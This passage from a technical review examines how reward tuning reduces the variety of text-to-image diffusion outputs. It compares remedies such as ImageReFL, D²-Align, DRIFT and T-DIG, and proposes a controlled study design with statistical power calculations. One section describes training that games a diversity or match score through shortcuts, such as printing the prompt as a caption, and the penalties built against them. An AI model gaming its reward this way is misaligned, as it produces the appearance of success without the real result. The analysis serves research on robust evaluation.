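Switching late preserves more variety but leaves the tuned model fewer steps to improve the image. With Stable Diffusion 1.5, an ordinary ReFL model needed about 30 of the 40 steps. Sorokin and colleagues therefore developed ImageReFL, a training method that adds noise to a real image, has the model remove it and rewards the result. The model learns to improve an image that already has a layout, so it needs only the last 10 steps, or the last five with SDXL. To limit overfitting, the team kept the usual noise-prediction objective and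 used an ordinary ReFL update every fourth time.

The table shows models trained on HPSv2.1. ImageReward is a reward model that was not used in training. The last column is the mean DINO distance between images from the same prompt.

| Base model | Method | HPSv2.1 | ImageReward | DINO distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SD 1.5 | ReFL throughout | 37.80 | 1.163 | 0.172 |
| SD 1.5 | ReFL with AIG | 36.07 | 1.024 | 0.231 |
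| SD 1.5 | ReFL after a switch | 36.83 | 1.070 | 0.220 |
| SD 1.5 | ImageReFL | 37.00 | 1.178 | 0.220 |
| SDXL | ReFL throughout | 39.31 | 1.475 | 0.153 |
| SDXL | ReFL with AIG | 37.48 | 1.295 | 0.233 |
| SDXL | ReFL after a switch | 37.02 | 1.445 | 0.232 |
| SDXL | ImageReFL | 37.00 | 1.519 | 0.212 |

All the remedies lowered the score that training had targeted. ImageReFL did not lower the ImageReward score, and with SDXL it raised that score by more than the margin of error (±0.018). This suggests that some of the lost HPSv2.1 score was not real quality. However, ImageReFL trained for 40 passes through the data and ReFL for 20, so the comparison isn't quite equal.

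These methods have limits. Jena and colleagues assume that a high-scoring image lies close to what the base model has begun to draw. This usually holds for style but may fail for the number or position of objects, and AIG did little to improve prompt match. Later steps can also bring back the tuned model's house style. On prompts for photographs, AIG matched the prompt slightly less well than scaling down the tuned weights did, because it kept more of the cartoon look.

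### Correcting the reward

Chen and colleagues change the reward itself. HPSv2.1 scores an image by comparing its embedding with the prompt's embedding, *e*. Their method, D²-Align, learns a vector *b* and compares the image with a shifted prompt:

*e*₋ + ω(*e*₊ − *e*₋),

where *e*₊ is *e* + *b* and *e*₋ is *e* − *b*, each rescaled to length one. The team sets ω to 1.5. Ignoring the rescaling, the shifted prompt is then *e* + 2*b*, so the new reward is roughly the old one plus a term that depends on the image and not on the prompt. That is the right form for cancelling a bias toward gloss, which also adds the same amount whatever the prompt asks for.

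It is less clear that *b* measures gloss. Training chooses the vector that gives the base model's images the highest corrected score, and that objective does not involve gloss or variety. The vector should therefore point toward images typical of the base model, and the correction may work partly by penalizing the tuned model for moving away from them.

D²-Align and the version of Flow-GRPO that also used a CLIP reward both reached 0.343 on HPSv2.1, so they can be compared at equal reward.

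| Model | HPSv2.1 | Style coverage | Layout variety | Tonal variance | GenEval |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FLUX | 0.310 | 0.179 | 0.563 | 0.408 | 0.663 |
| Flow-GRPO, HPSv2.1 + CLIP | 0.343 | 0.133 | 0.506 | 0.316 | 0.636 |
| D²-Align, HPSv2.1 | 0.343 | 0.253 | 0.636 | 0.412 | 0.636 |

D²-Align kept much more variety for the same reward and exceeded the base model, but it followed instructions about objects and positions slightly less well than FLUX. The team tuned the image model for 20 steps with D²-Align and 300 with Flow-GRPO, so the shorter training may account for part of the difference.

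### Rewarding differences within a group

GRPO already generates several images for each prompt, so it can also reward them for being different. In *DiverseGRPO*, Liu and colleagues measure the DreamSim distance between every pair of images in a group and sort the images into clusters. They then add a bonus to each image's quality score, equal to a fixed weight times √(*N*/*n*), where *N* is the number of images in the group and *n* is the number in that image's cluster. If 16 apple pictures form clusters of 12, three and one, √(*N*/*n*) is 1.15 for each picture in the largest cluster, 2.31 for each in the cluster of three, and 4 for the remaining picture.

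The method also replaces the KL penalty, which is weakest in the early steps. For the first four steps it penalises the squared distance between the tuned and base models' means, without dividing by the amount of noise, and it applies no penalty after that. DreamSim distance was 13.9 to 18.8% higher than with Flow-GRPO without KL, and the quality scores were slightly higher too.

In *Beyond the Dirac Delta*, Liu and colleagues propose a method called DRIFT, which has three parts:

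- It generates twice as many images as it needs and trains on a closely related half, leaving out those with extreme rewards.
- It adds noise to the prompt's embedding during training, mostly in the early denoising steps.
- It gives each image a bonus for its distance from the rest of the group.

The team compared both methods with the base model. The last two columns show how much of the variety lost under GRPO remained with DRIFT, based on DreamSim and CLIP distances.

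| Base model and reward | Base | GRPO | DiverseGRPO | DRIFT | Loss avoided, DreamSim | Loss avoided, CLIP |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SD 1.5, PickScore | 0.748 | 0.380 | 0.450 | 0.570 | 52% | 20% |
| SD 1.5, HPSv2 | 0.748 | 0.425 | 0.489 | 0.574 | 46% | 21% |
| SD 3.5 Medium, PickScore | 0.647 | 0.376 | 0.440 | 0.469 | 34% | 23% |
| SD 3.5 Medium, HPSv2 | 0.647 | 0.387 | 0.407 | 0.446 | 23% | 24% |

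Models trained with DRIFT still lost much of their variety, but they scored much higher on reward than models trained with GRPO. With Stable Diffusion 1.5 and PickScore, for example, DRIFT reached 0.92 and GRPO 0.59 on a scale from 0 to 1. This is surprising because GRPO optimizes only the reward, so with enough training it should score at least as high. Varied images may have helped DRIFT find better ones, but it also generated twice as many candidates as GRPO. A comparison with equal compute would help separate these explanations.

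The team also presents a proof that the diversity bonus leaves the best possible model unchanged. The proof can't apply to the bonus as they use it, because the total reward becomes the original reward plus a multiple of the finished image's diversity. If one image has a reward of 1.0 and a bonus of 0.1, and another has a reward of 0.9 and a bonus of 0.5, the second has the higher total despite its lower original reward. Changing the best model is desirable, since the best model under the original reward is the collapsed one.

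### A bonus for perceptual entropy

Tan and colleagues' method, Perc-EC, adds a bonus for perceptual entropy to each image's reward. Perceptual entropy is their measure of how widely the results of one noisy step scatter in an encoder's embedding. A variant, Perc-VC, rewards that scatter relative to the scatter in the compressed representation, which doesn't shrink during tuning. In both methods, a weight λ sets the size of the bonus. The versions in the table use PickScore's encoder.

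| Model | PickScore | ImageReward | DINO distance | CLIP distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FLUX | 0.226 | 1.089 | 0.70 | 0.49 |
| Flow-GRPO | 0.243 | 1.375 | 0.54 | 0.35 |
| Flow-GRPO with KL | 0.233 | 1.289 | 0.61 | 0.41 |
| Perc-VC, λ = 0.03 | 0.246 | 1.489 | 0.61 | 0.44 |
| Perc-EC, λ = 0.05 | 0.240 | 1.446 | 0.66 | 0.52 |
| Perc-EC, λ = 0.10 | 0.235 | 1.340 | 0.78 | 0.74 |
| Perc-VC, λ = 0.10 | 0.240 | 1.335 | 0.73 | 0.80 |

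With a small bonus, Perc-VC beat Flow-GRPO on both quality and variety but remained less varied than FLUX. With a larger bonus, both methods beat FLUX on everything in the table, but their quality scores fell below Flow-GRPO's. Each method therefore still trades quality for variety as the bonus grows, although from a better starting point than ordinary tuning. The bonus adds about 1% to the time per update.

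### Varying the prompt instead

Khanuja and colleagues change the prompts instead of the image model. In their tool, T-DIG, a user types a prompt and names something to vary, and a language model writes several more specific prompts. If the user wants apples in different colours, the new prompts might describe a green apple, a yellow one and a dark red one. The team trains the language model with GRPO, rewarding it for how much the whole set varies in the way the user requested.

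Using a language model to vary the prompts, together with special training, raised the diversity score across four open image models to an average of 2.3 times that of ordinary samples, while prompt match fell by less than 2%. More than half of the gain came from varying the prompts without training. With Qwen-Image, the score rose from 0.124 to 0.268 without training and to 0.379 with it. Raters saw only a modest difference between the trained and untrained versions. When the winning set had to match the prompt at least as well as the other, they favoured the trained version in 58.3% of comparisons for Qwen-Image and 52.6% for Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large.

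This approach also works with closed models, because it doesn't need access to their weights. But it can only get variety that the image model can still produce on request. It would help version A from the earlier example, which draws the same red apple every time, if it can still draw a green one. It wouldn't help version B, which turns a requested woodcut into a glossy painting, or version C, which can't draw an okapi.

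### How training can game a diversity score

Like a preference score, a diversity score can be misleading because training may raise it in an easier way than the intended one. The easiest way to make four pictures differ is to draw four different things, regardless of the prompt. When Khanuja and colleagues rewarded diversity alone in the experiment described earlier, the score nearly doubled but the pictures matched the prompt far less well.

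The team added several penalties to prevent this and other shortcuts.

| Shortcut | Penalty |
|---|---|
| Draw something the user didn't ask for | Applies when an image matches the prompt less well than ordinary samples do |
| Write long prompts that also change unrelated details | Applies when a prompt grows by more than 20 words |
| Print the prompt as a caption in the picture, which raises the match score | Applies when HPSv3 falls below its average for ordinary samples |
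| Replace the whole picture when the user asked for an edit | Applies when an edited picture moves too far from the original |

The HPSv3 penalty may teach the language model to avoid dim or ugly variations even when a user wants them, because this reward model often gives low scores to deliberately unattractive pictures. With the team's weighting, a set whose images all fall three points below the threshold loses 0.15 from its reward, which is more than Qwen-Image's ordinary diversity score of 0.124.

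Poor images can also inflate a diversity bonus, since a distorted picture is unlike the others in its group. DRIFT limits the bonus for any one image, which reduces the incentive to generate distorted pictures but doesn't check whether an image is correct.

Training may also raise the score it uses more than it raises visible variety. DRIFT uses DreamSim distances in training, and with Stable Diffusion 1.5 it avoided about half the loss of diversity measured by DreamSim but only a fifth of the loss measured by CLIP. Results from Tan and colleagues show a similar pattern. Perc-VC with λ = 0.10, using PickScore's encoder, a fine-tuned version of CLIP, raised the CLIP distance 63% above the base model's but the DINO distance only 4%. The images may differ in ways that CLIP detects better than DINO, but someone has to look at them to find out. A tester should therefore use both human judges and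 a measure of variety that played no part in training.

### What human judges preferred

The table gives the main human results for three of the remedies.

| Remedy | Compared with | Result on variety | Result on quality |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageReFL | Ordinary ReFL | Won 68.5–77.3% | Won 45.9% on visual appeal in one set-up, 68.8–73.3% in the others |
| D²-Align | FLUX and three tuned versions | 35.2% of votes for faces, 37.3% for style, 33.7% for tone | 48.2% of votes for overall preference |
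| Perc-EC | Flow-GRPO | Won 82% | Won 38%, lost 43% |

Of these studies, only the D²-Align study included the base model. D²-Align led the voting on both variety and quality among five models, where an equal share would be 20%. This is the most direct human evidence that a tuned model can improve on its base model in both respects, but only 20 people took part, and the method's developers ran the study.

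In the study by Jena and colleagues, raters also favoured AIG over the ordinary tuned model on diversity and quality. The main evidence for DiverseGRPO and DRIFT comes from automatic scores.

For Perc-EC, 20 graduate students and researchers judged 20 pairs of image sets, with five judgements per pair. The quality result is too close to show a winner, but Perc-EC won 64% of the judgements on overall preference. Variety seems to have decided the choice when quality was similar. But the participants also answered a question about diversity, which may have made them pay more attention to it than they normally would.

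### When users want images to vary

Variation is sometimes a fault. Lee and colleagues, who developed ADAPT to draw rare concepts, treat differences between runs as a defect. If a prompt asks for a horned, bearded raccoon and one seed draws it but the next leaves out the horns, the second image is wrong. A user may also want consistency in details the prompt doesn't mention, such as when illustrating a story with the same character on every page.

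Other users want a choice. Khanuja and colleagues collected 405 requests for variation from 58 people who used their tool, and 89% of participants found asking for variation more useful than accepting the default samples. The requests differed even for the same prompt. Shown pictures of people at a table with laptops and books, one user wanted to vary the laptops and the camera angle, another wanted the people to do different things, and a third asked for different ethnicities.

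The 89% figure probably overstates demand among ordinary users. The team recruited people to try a tool for requesting variation, which gave them a reason to look for something to change. The result is also evidence of demand for variation that users can direct, rather than variation that depends on the seed. A model that changes the background with every seed might still not satisfy a user who wants different laptops.

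These differences favour methods that users can adjust. T-DIG lets them choose what varies, how strongly it varies and whether to generate 2, 4, 8 or 16 images. AIG and the switch between models are simpler, but let users control only how much the images vary, not what changes. A bonus during training sets one level of variety for everybody.

That bonus could also do harm when the prompt is precise. If the prompt already fixes most of the picture, the model can earn much of the bonus only by changing minor details or getting something wrong. In *Beyond the Dirac Delta*, Liu and colleagues acknowledge that DRIFT is mainly for tasks with several valid outputs. A test of any remedy should therefore include both open and precise prompts. A good remedy would produce more varied images for "a cookie" while still making every cookie round when the user asks for a round one.

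## How would a study show that the reward caused the narrowing?

A study would need to compare a base model with tuned versions of the same model, saved at several points as the reward rises, and with a control version trained for just as long on meaningless scores. None of the experiments described so far does all of this. Comparing finished models from two companies can't show that the reward caused the narrowing, because model size, training data, guidance and distillation also affect how varied the images are.

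### Model size and training data

Teotia and colleagues designed DIMCIM to separate what a model draws by default from what it can draw on request. They chose 30 everyday objects and had a language model write 930 prompts that leave the object's attributes open, such as "A table in a living room". Another 14,641 prompts specify one attribute value, such as "A metal dining table in a living room". A vision-language model then scored how clearly each image showed each possible value.

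For a value a, such as "metal", let S(a) be its mean score minus the mean score of the other values. The Does-It score is 1 minus the average magnitude of S(a) over the open prompts. The Can-It score is the average of S(a) over the prompts that ask for a. Suppose tables generated from an open prompt score 0.9 for wood, 0.2 for glass and 0.1 for metal. S is then 0.75 for wood, −0.30 for glass and −0.45 for metal, which gives a Does-It score of 0.5. Equal scores for all three materials would give a Does-It score of 1.

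| Model | Parameters | Guidance | Does-It (variety by default) | Can-It (obeys requests) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LDM2.1 | 1.5 billion | 7.5 | 0.815 | 0.299 |
| Flow-Int | 1.9 billion | 7.5 | 0.802 | 0.315 |
| LDM3.5L | 8.1 billion | 7.5 | 0.799 | 0.374 |
| FLUX.1-dev | 12 billion | 7.5 | 0.785 | 0.326 |
| Flow-Int | 1.9 billion | 5.0 | 0.809 | 0.309 |
| Flow-Int | 1.9 billion | 2.0 | 0.839 | 0.261 |

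Larger models produced less varied images by default, and their images mostly matched requests better, although FLUX.1-dev's matched less well than those of the smaller LDM3.5L. Stronger guidance had the same two effects on a single model. Raising Flow-Int's guidance from 2.0 to 7.5 lowered its Does-It score by 0.037, more than the 0.030 gap between the most and least varied of the four models. A tester who compared two models at different guidance settings could therefore mistake the effect of the setting for a difference between the models.

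The scoring may cause part of this trade-off. If a model draws tables so badly that no material is recognisable, every value scores near zero and the Does-It score is close to 1. Weak models and weak guidance could both score better because of this.

Training data matters too. Teotia and colleagues trained a version of Flow-Int on one public collection of captioned images and applied the same scoring to the collection itself. The collection's scores for individual attribute values correlated at 0.85 with those of the generated images. Rassin and colleagues found a similar match for captions that leave an attribute open. There were exceptions, such as flying birds, which were fairly common in the training images but which the model seldom drew unless prompted to.

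### Guidance

Guidance narrows a model's output through nearly the same formula as reward tuning. Metzer, Elad and colleagues (2026), in *Perception–Alignment Tradeoff in CFG Based Sampling*, start from the two estimates that the network makes at each step, one with the prompt and one without. Guidance exaggerates the difference between them. At each noise level it aims at the distribution

p_s(x) ∝ p(x | prompt) · (p(x | prompt) / p(x))^s,

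where s is the usual guidance number minus 1. This is the formula for p_opt with log(p(x | prompt)/p(x)) as the reward and 1/s as β. An image earns more the more typical it is of the prompt compared with images in general.

In the harbour example, the base model draws 60% photographs, 30% watercolours and 10% glossy paintings. If images in general are 60% photographs, 10% watercolours and 30% glossy paintings, watercolours are three times as common among harbours as among all images. At a guidance of 5, s is 4 and the watercolour share is multiplied by 3⁴, or 81, before rescaling. Watercolours then make up about 98% of the target, although nobody has rewarded them. Real samplers don't reproduce this target exactly, as Metzer and colleagues show, but their pictures narrow in the same way.

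Raising guidance narrows the images faster for some prompts than for others. With a small version of FLUX.2, pictures of houses still had different buildings and framing at a guidance of 13. But by 6.25, a recommended setting for that model, corgis in space all sat in the same pose on a bicycle in front of a galaxy. In Stable Diffusion 1.5, the team found that guidance strengthened unusual prompts such as "a dog in space" more readily than plain ones such as "a dog". Researchers comparing rare and common prompts could therefore mistake a difference in how the prompts respond to guidance for an effect of the reward.

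### Distillation

Many released models have also undergone distillation, which trains a fast "student" model to imitate a slower "teacher". *A First-Step Bias Restores Lost Diversity in Diffusion Model Distillation* (Tang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) compared three students with their teachers on the same 100 prompts, using ten starting noises per prompt. The table gives two preference scores and the mean DINO distance between images from the same prompt.

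| Model | Distance: teacher | Distance: student | PickScore: teacher | PickScore: student | HPSv2.1: teacher | HPSv2.1: student |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion 3 Medium | 0.269 | 0.214 | 22.52 | 22.65 | 0.290 | 0.309 |
| Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium | 0.283 | 0.236 | 22.48 | 22.73 | 0.285 | 0.304 |
| FLUX.1-dev | 0.242 | 0.158 | 23.05 | 23.15 | 0.303 | 0.313 |

Variety fell by 17 to 35%, while both preference scores rose. A tester who saw only the students' scores might conclude that they had been tuned on PickScore. The two Stable Diffusion students learned only to match their teachers' output, so their results show that a high preference score and low variety can occur together without reward tuning. The FLUX student is a weaker example, because *SenseFlow* (2025) reports that one part of its training nudges the model toward images that people prefer.

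Guidance may account for some of the distillation effect. The Stable Diffusion 3 teacher ran at a guidance of 7 and the student at 1, and *Phased DMD* (2025) likewise compares base models at 4 with distilled ones at 1. Using the same number on both sides wouldn't make these comparisons fair, because a student that imitates a guided teacher inherits some of the guidance. When Tang and colleagues repaired the student by training its first step to follow the teacher, raising the teacher's guidance from 1 to 10 cut the repaired student's distance from 0.313 to 0.287 and generally raised the preference scores.

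A tester also cannot identify the cause from where in the process variety disappears, because distillation and reward tuning both remove much of it early in denoising. When Tang and colleagues replaced only the student's first step with the teacher's steps over the same interval, the distance rose from 0.214 to 0.312, higher than the teacher's own. *Distilling Diversity and Control in Diffusion Models* (2025) also found that distilled models settle the structure of the image in the first step.

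### Models that were narrow to begin with

Some models produce near-copies even before the tuning under study. In *Don't Settle at the Mode!*, Bhat, Parihar and colleagues (2026) show that FLUX.1-dev repeatedly draws almost the same picture for "a portrait photo of a woman". Adding random noise to the network's internal features made the pictures more varied, so the model could draw a wider range than it normally did. *Phased DMD* reports that its method barely improved variety with Qwen-Image, and attributes this to the base model's limited variety.

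These examples show why a tuned model's low score means little without the score of the model it came from. They don't prove that ordinary training alone causes the problem, because FLUX.1-dev had probably already received some aesthetic tuning, as Guo and colleagues suspect.

Suppose raters count two apple colours in one company's images and six in another's. The first company's model could have been tuned more heavily on a reward. It could also be larger, distilled, run at a higher guidance scale or trained on photographs of red apples. Any of these differences could explain the counts, and companies seldom publish enough to rule any of them out.

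### One base model, several checkpoints

The rest of this section proposes a study that could isolate the effect of the reward. The numbers are invented unless they come from a named study.

The tester starts with an open base model such as Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium and tunes it with Flow-GRPO, using PickScore as the reward and saving several checkpoints (copies of the weights) as the reward rises. The base model may have had some preference tuning before its release. The tuned checkpoints inherit that earlier tuning, so the comparison is still valid, but it measures only the effect of the additional tuning.

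*Annotations Mitigate Post-Training Mode Collapse* (2026) uses this kind of pairing for language models. It compares each base model with its official instruction-tuned version, which keeps the network design and the original training data fixed. However, developers usually tune a model in several stages and may use the reward only in the last one. *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?* (2026) followed two language models through the same three stages and found that they lost diversity at different stages. In one model, the reinforcement learning stage increased the diversity of meaning on most tasks. To judge the effect of the reward, a tester therefore needs the weights from just before and just after the reward stage.

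The checkpoints show whether variety falls as the reward rises. Tan and colleagues fitted such a relationship within their own training runs,

reward = −a · exp(perceptual entropy) + b,

where a and b are positive constants. In *Beyond the Dirac Delta*, Liu and colleagues plotted reward against diversity at intervals during tuning, so that they could compare two ways of choosing training images at equal reward. At the same reward, one kept 9 to 31% more diversity than the other, depending on the measure. How much variety a model loses therefore depends on the training method as well as the reward, and the study's conclusion should name both.

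The reward could have caused the narrowing even if variety didn't fall at every checkpoint. In the harbour example, mild tuning increased the effective number of looks before stronger tuning reduced it. A steady fall wouldn't prove that the reward was the cause, because anything that drifts during training will also correlate with the reward.

The study therefore needs a control run with the same base model, prompts, algorithm and number of updates, but with the scores shuffled among the images in each group before every update. The updates stay about the same size, but no look consistently scores higher than another. If variety falls as much as in the real run, further training in general caused the loss.

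Another run with a different real reward would show whether the narrowing depends on what PickScore in particular rewards. Guo and colleagues come closest to this by comparing two versions of Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium that other researchers had tuned with Flow-GRPO, one on PickScore and one on GenEval. When captions asked for unattractive pictures, the base model's images averaged 6.54 on HPSv3, the GenEval model's 6.55 and the PickScore model's 10.68. Unless the two training runs differed in some other way, the choice of reward explains why only one model moved toward conventional beauty. The test used one image per caption, though, so it can't show whether either model lost variety between seeds.

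The tester should also repeat each training run, ideally at least three times. *Reward Score Matching* (2026) reports that results for one tuning method varied so much between runs that early advantages should be interpreted cautiously. Testing more prompts doesn't measure this variation. Tang and colleagues note that their error margins for a video model cover variation across prompts but not across training runs, and the same would be true of any study with a single tuned model. The tester should also save everything, including the baseline's checkpoints. In one experiment in *Reward Score Matching*, the team couldn't compare images with the baseline's because nobody had kept those checkpoints.

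### The same seeds, and enough of them

Every checkpoint gets the same seeds, sampler, guidance and other settings. Li, Le and colleagues (2024), in *Enhancing Compositional Text-to-Image Generation with Reliable Random Seeds*, measured how much accuracy can vary between seeds. They prompted Stable Diffusion 2.1 for four objects of various kinds and generated 480 images from each of five seeds. The best seed gave the right number of objects 41.0% of the time and the worst 28.3%. On new kinds of object, the same two seeds scored 38.3% and 17.5%. If each model used different seeds, a gap like that could be mistaken for an effect of tuning.

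Guidance needs an extra check because tuning may change how strongly a model responds to it. The tester can run the whole comparison at the recommended guidance setting and again at a lower one. If the tuned model is less varied only at the higher setting, the loss comes from the combination of tuning and high guidance.

### Matching rare prompts with common ones

The study needs to pair each rare prompt with a common prompt of the same type that has about the same length and level of detail, and the same attribute for raters to count.

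| Type | Rare prompt | Common partner | Attribute to count |
|---|---|---|---|
| Entity | An okapi | A horse | Pose |
| Artwork | A harbour in the style of a little-known painter | A harbour in the style of Van Gogh | Composition |
| Scene | A snowy beach | A sunny beach | Viewpoint |

The artwork prompts describe a new picture in a painter's style, because a named painting has only one correct appearance. Caption counts can confirm that an entity or artist is rare, and people can rate how unusual a scene is. Because both prompts in a pair are about equally specific, the pairing also reduces the guidance problem, but it can't eliminate it.

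Neither the test prompts nor their subjects should appear in the tuning set. Prompt lists for tuning mention horses far more often than okapis. If the study tested subjects used in tuning, a larger loss of diversity for horses might reflect the tuning rather than how common horses are. The tester could measure this effect with a separate group of prompts from the tuning set, but should keep that group out of the main comparison.

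The base model may also draw some rare subjects correctly so seldom that a drop in their success rate would be too small to measure. The tester could exclude subjects that the base model gets right less than, say, 20% of the time, as long as the main measurement uses fresh seeds. Otherwise the list will favour subjects that did well by chance in the screening, and their success rate will appear to fall even if tuning did nothing.

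### Three judgements, made separately

Raters judge whether each image shows the requested subject, how good each image is, and how varied a set of images is. Different people should do each task, or the same people at different times, because a rater who has just scored an okapi image highly for quality may be more forgiving about its missing stripes. Raters should not know which model made the images.

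To judge variety, raters see eight correct images from each model side by side and count the values of the named attribute in each set before choosing the more varied set, as in the DeepMind study. The tester draws ten random sets of eight from 20 correct images per model. If the base model draws okapis correctly 40% of the time and the tuned model 22%, collecting those 20 takes about 50 images on average from the base model and about 91 from the tuned one.

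### Working the comparison

The table shows invented averages for one tuned checkpoint. The last column is the change on rare prompts minus the change on common ones, which economists call a difference in differences.

| Measure | Common: base | Common: tuned | Change | Rare: base | Rare: tuned | Change | Rare change minus common change |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct images | 96% | 95% | −1 point | 40% | 22% | −18 points | −17 points |
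| Quality, from 1 to 10 | 6.0 | 7.0 | +1.0 | 5.5 | 6.4 | +0.9 | −0.1 |
| Values among eight correct images | 5.0 | 3.5 | −1.5 | 4.0 | 1.8 | −2.2 | −0.7 |

Tuning removed 1.5 values on common prompts and 2.2 on rare ones, a difference of 0.7. The model also became much less likely to draw a rare subject at all. Image quality improved by about the same amount on both kinds of prompt, so measuring quality alone would not have revealed these losses.

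Now suppose the control run with shuffled scores ended at 4.8 values for common prompts and 3.7 for rare ones, losses of 0.2 and 0.3. Subtracting these from the losses in the run with real scores leaves the loss that the real scores caused, which is 1.3 for common prompts and 1.9 for rare ones. The extra loss for rare prompts shrinks to 0.6.

Measuring the loss in percentages instead of values can reverse which prompts lost more. If rare prompts had started at 3.0 values instead of 4.0 and still ended at 1.8, they would have lost 1.2 values, fewer than the 1.5 lost on common prompts. In percentages, they would have lost more, 40% compared with 30%. Both calculations are valid, so the tester should choose the main measure before seeing the results and report both. The starting level also limits the possible loss. A set always shows at least one value, so a subject that starts at 1.5 can't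 lose more than half a value.

The next table gives some other patterns, assuming that the control run hardly changed.

| Change on common prompts | Change on rare prompts | Rare minus common | Likely meaning |
|---|---|---|---|
| −1.5 | −1.5 | 0 | Tuning narrows everything, and rarity makes no difference |
| −0.1 | −1.6 | −1.5 | Tuning narrows mainly rare subjects, so a test with everyday prompts would miss it |
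| −1.5 | −0.2 | +1.3 | Rare subjects kept their variety, or had almost none to lose |
| 0 | 0 | 0 | Tuning caused no measurable narrowing, even if both models draw near-copies |

The share of correct images can change the interpretation. If it drops from 40% to 5% but the correct okapis are as varied as before, the model has lost most of its ability to draw okapis. If the control run loses as much variety as the tuned one, none of these patterns is evidence that the reward caused the narrowing.

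### How many concepts are enough?

As in the DeepMind study by Albuquerque and colleagues, the unit of evidence is the concept, such as "okapi", and not the individual rating.

With 86 concepts and no ties, the base model would win on variety about 43 times by chance, with a standard deviation of √86/2, or about 4.6. It would need at least 53 wins (62%) for a significant result in a two-sided binomial test at the 5% level. With 52 wins, the p-value is about 0.07.

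Counting each set comparison, rather than each concept, would overstate the evidence. Suppose the base model won 516 of 860 comparisons, or 60%. If the comparisons were independent, the probability of a result that lopsided arising by chance would be below one in 100 million. But if grouping them by concept gives 52 wins among 86 concepts, the result isn't statistically significant.

The same threshold works for comparing rare and common prompts. For each of the 86 matched pairs, such as okapis and horses, the tester subtracts the common subject's change from the rare subject's, then counts the pairs in which the rare subject lost more diversity. To say how much more, the tester also needs a margin of error. If the average difference is −0.7 and the standard deviation of the differences is 2.5, the 95% interval is −0.7 ± 1.96 × 2.5/√86, or roughly −1.2 to −0.2.

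Ten set pairs per concept, five raters and 32 seconds per rating come to

86 × 10 × 5 × 32 = 137,600 seconds,

or about 38 hours for each pair of models. Rare and common prompts together take 76 hours, and comparing three checkpoints with the base model takes about 229. The control run and repeated training runs add more.

Checking correctness could take as long again. Three raters would need about 72 hours in total to check 100 images of each of 86 rare subjects from each of two models, assuming five seconds per image.

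With a fixed budget, adding concepts is usually better than adding ratings. Halving the set pairs per concept from ten to five would pay for 172 concepts, and the threshold would fall to 100 wins, or 58%. If the base model really wins on 65% of concepts, a study with 86 concepts would detect this about 78% of the time, and one with 172 about 97% of the time. Using five set pairs makes each concept's result less reliable, which might lower the win rate to 62%, but the larger study would still detect the difference about 87% of the time. Researchers could also use automatic scores to choose the one or two checkpoints most worth showing to human judges.

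### Ties

Raters can call two sets equally diverse, so some concepts will tie. The usual binomial test excludes ties, so if 20 of the 86 concepts tie, the base model needs 42 wins among the other 66.

Dropping ties can make a small effect look widespread. If 60 concepts tied and the base model won 19 of the remaining 26, the result would be statistically significant, although tuning made no visible difference for most concepts. The tester should publish wins, losses and ties together, along with the average difference in counts.

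A non-significant result doesn't prove that tuning preserved variety. If each model won 43 concepts, the 95% interval for the base model's true win rate would run from about 39% to 61%, which still allows a modest loss. To claim that tuning did no harm, the tester should decide in advance how large a loss would matter and show that the interval excludes a loss that large.

### Raters who have never seen an okapi

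A rater who doesn't know what an okapi looks like may accept a picture of a zebra with a brown body. Raters therefore need varied reference photographs, and every rater should see the same photographs for both models.

Before the main task, raters could sort real photographs of okapis and similar animals. This would identify people who can't tell the animals apart even with references. The tester must set the passing score before seeing any results, because removing raters afterwards could bias the outcome.

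Artworks are harder to judge, because recognising a minor painter's style takes more than matching a shape. The tester could recruit raters with art training, or show labelled examples of each value that raters have to count. If raters still can't answer for 30% of the rare prompts and 2% of the common ones, the rare prompts left in the comparison will mainly be the subjects people know best.

### Closed models

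An outside tester can't apply this design to a closed model such as Nano Banana, because Google hasn't released a base version. The service may also rewrite prompts or hide the seed. The tester can still measure how varied the model's images are and whether it draws rare subjects, but can't tell what caused any weakness.

Comparing an old version of a model with a new one doesn't isolate the effect of the reward, since developers may change the size, data, guidance and reward all at once. Comparing a public pair, such as the two versions of Krea 2, shows only the combined effect of everything that changed between them. Developers could run the study themselves if they kept checkpoints from before and after reward tuning. They could also let outside researchers submit prompts and seeds to both checkpoints and receive only the images, which would reveal far less than releasing the weights.
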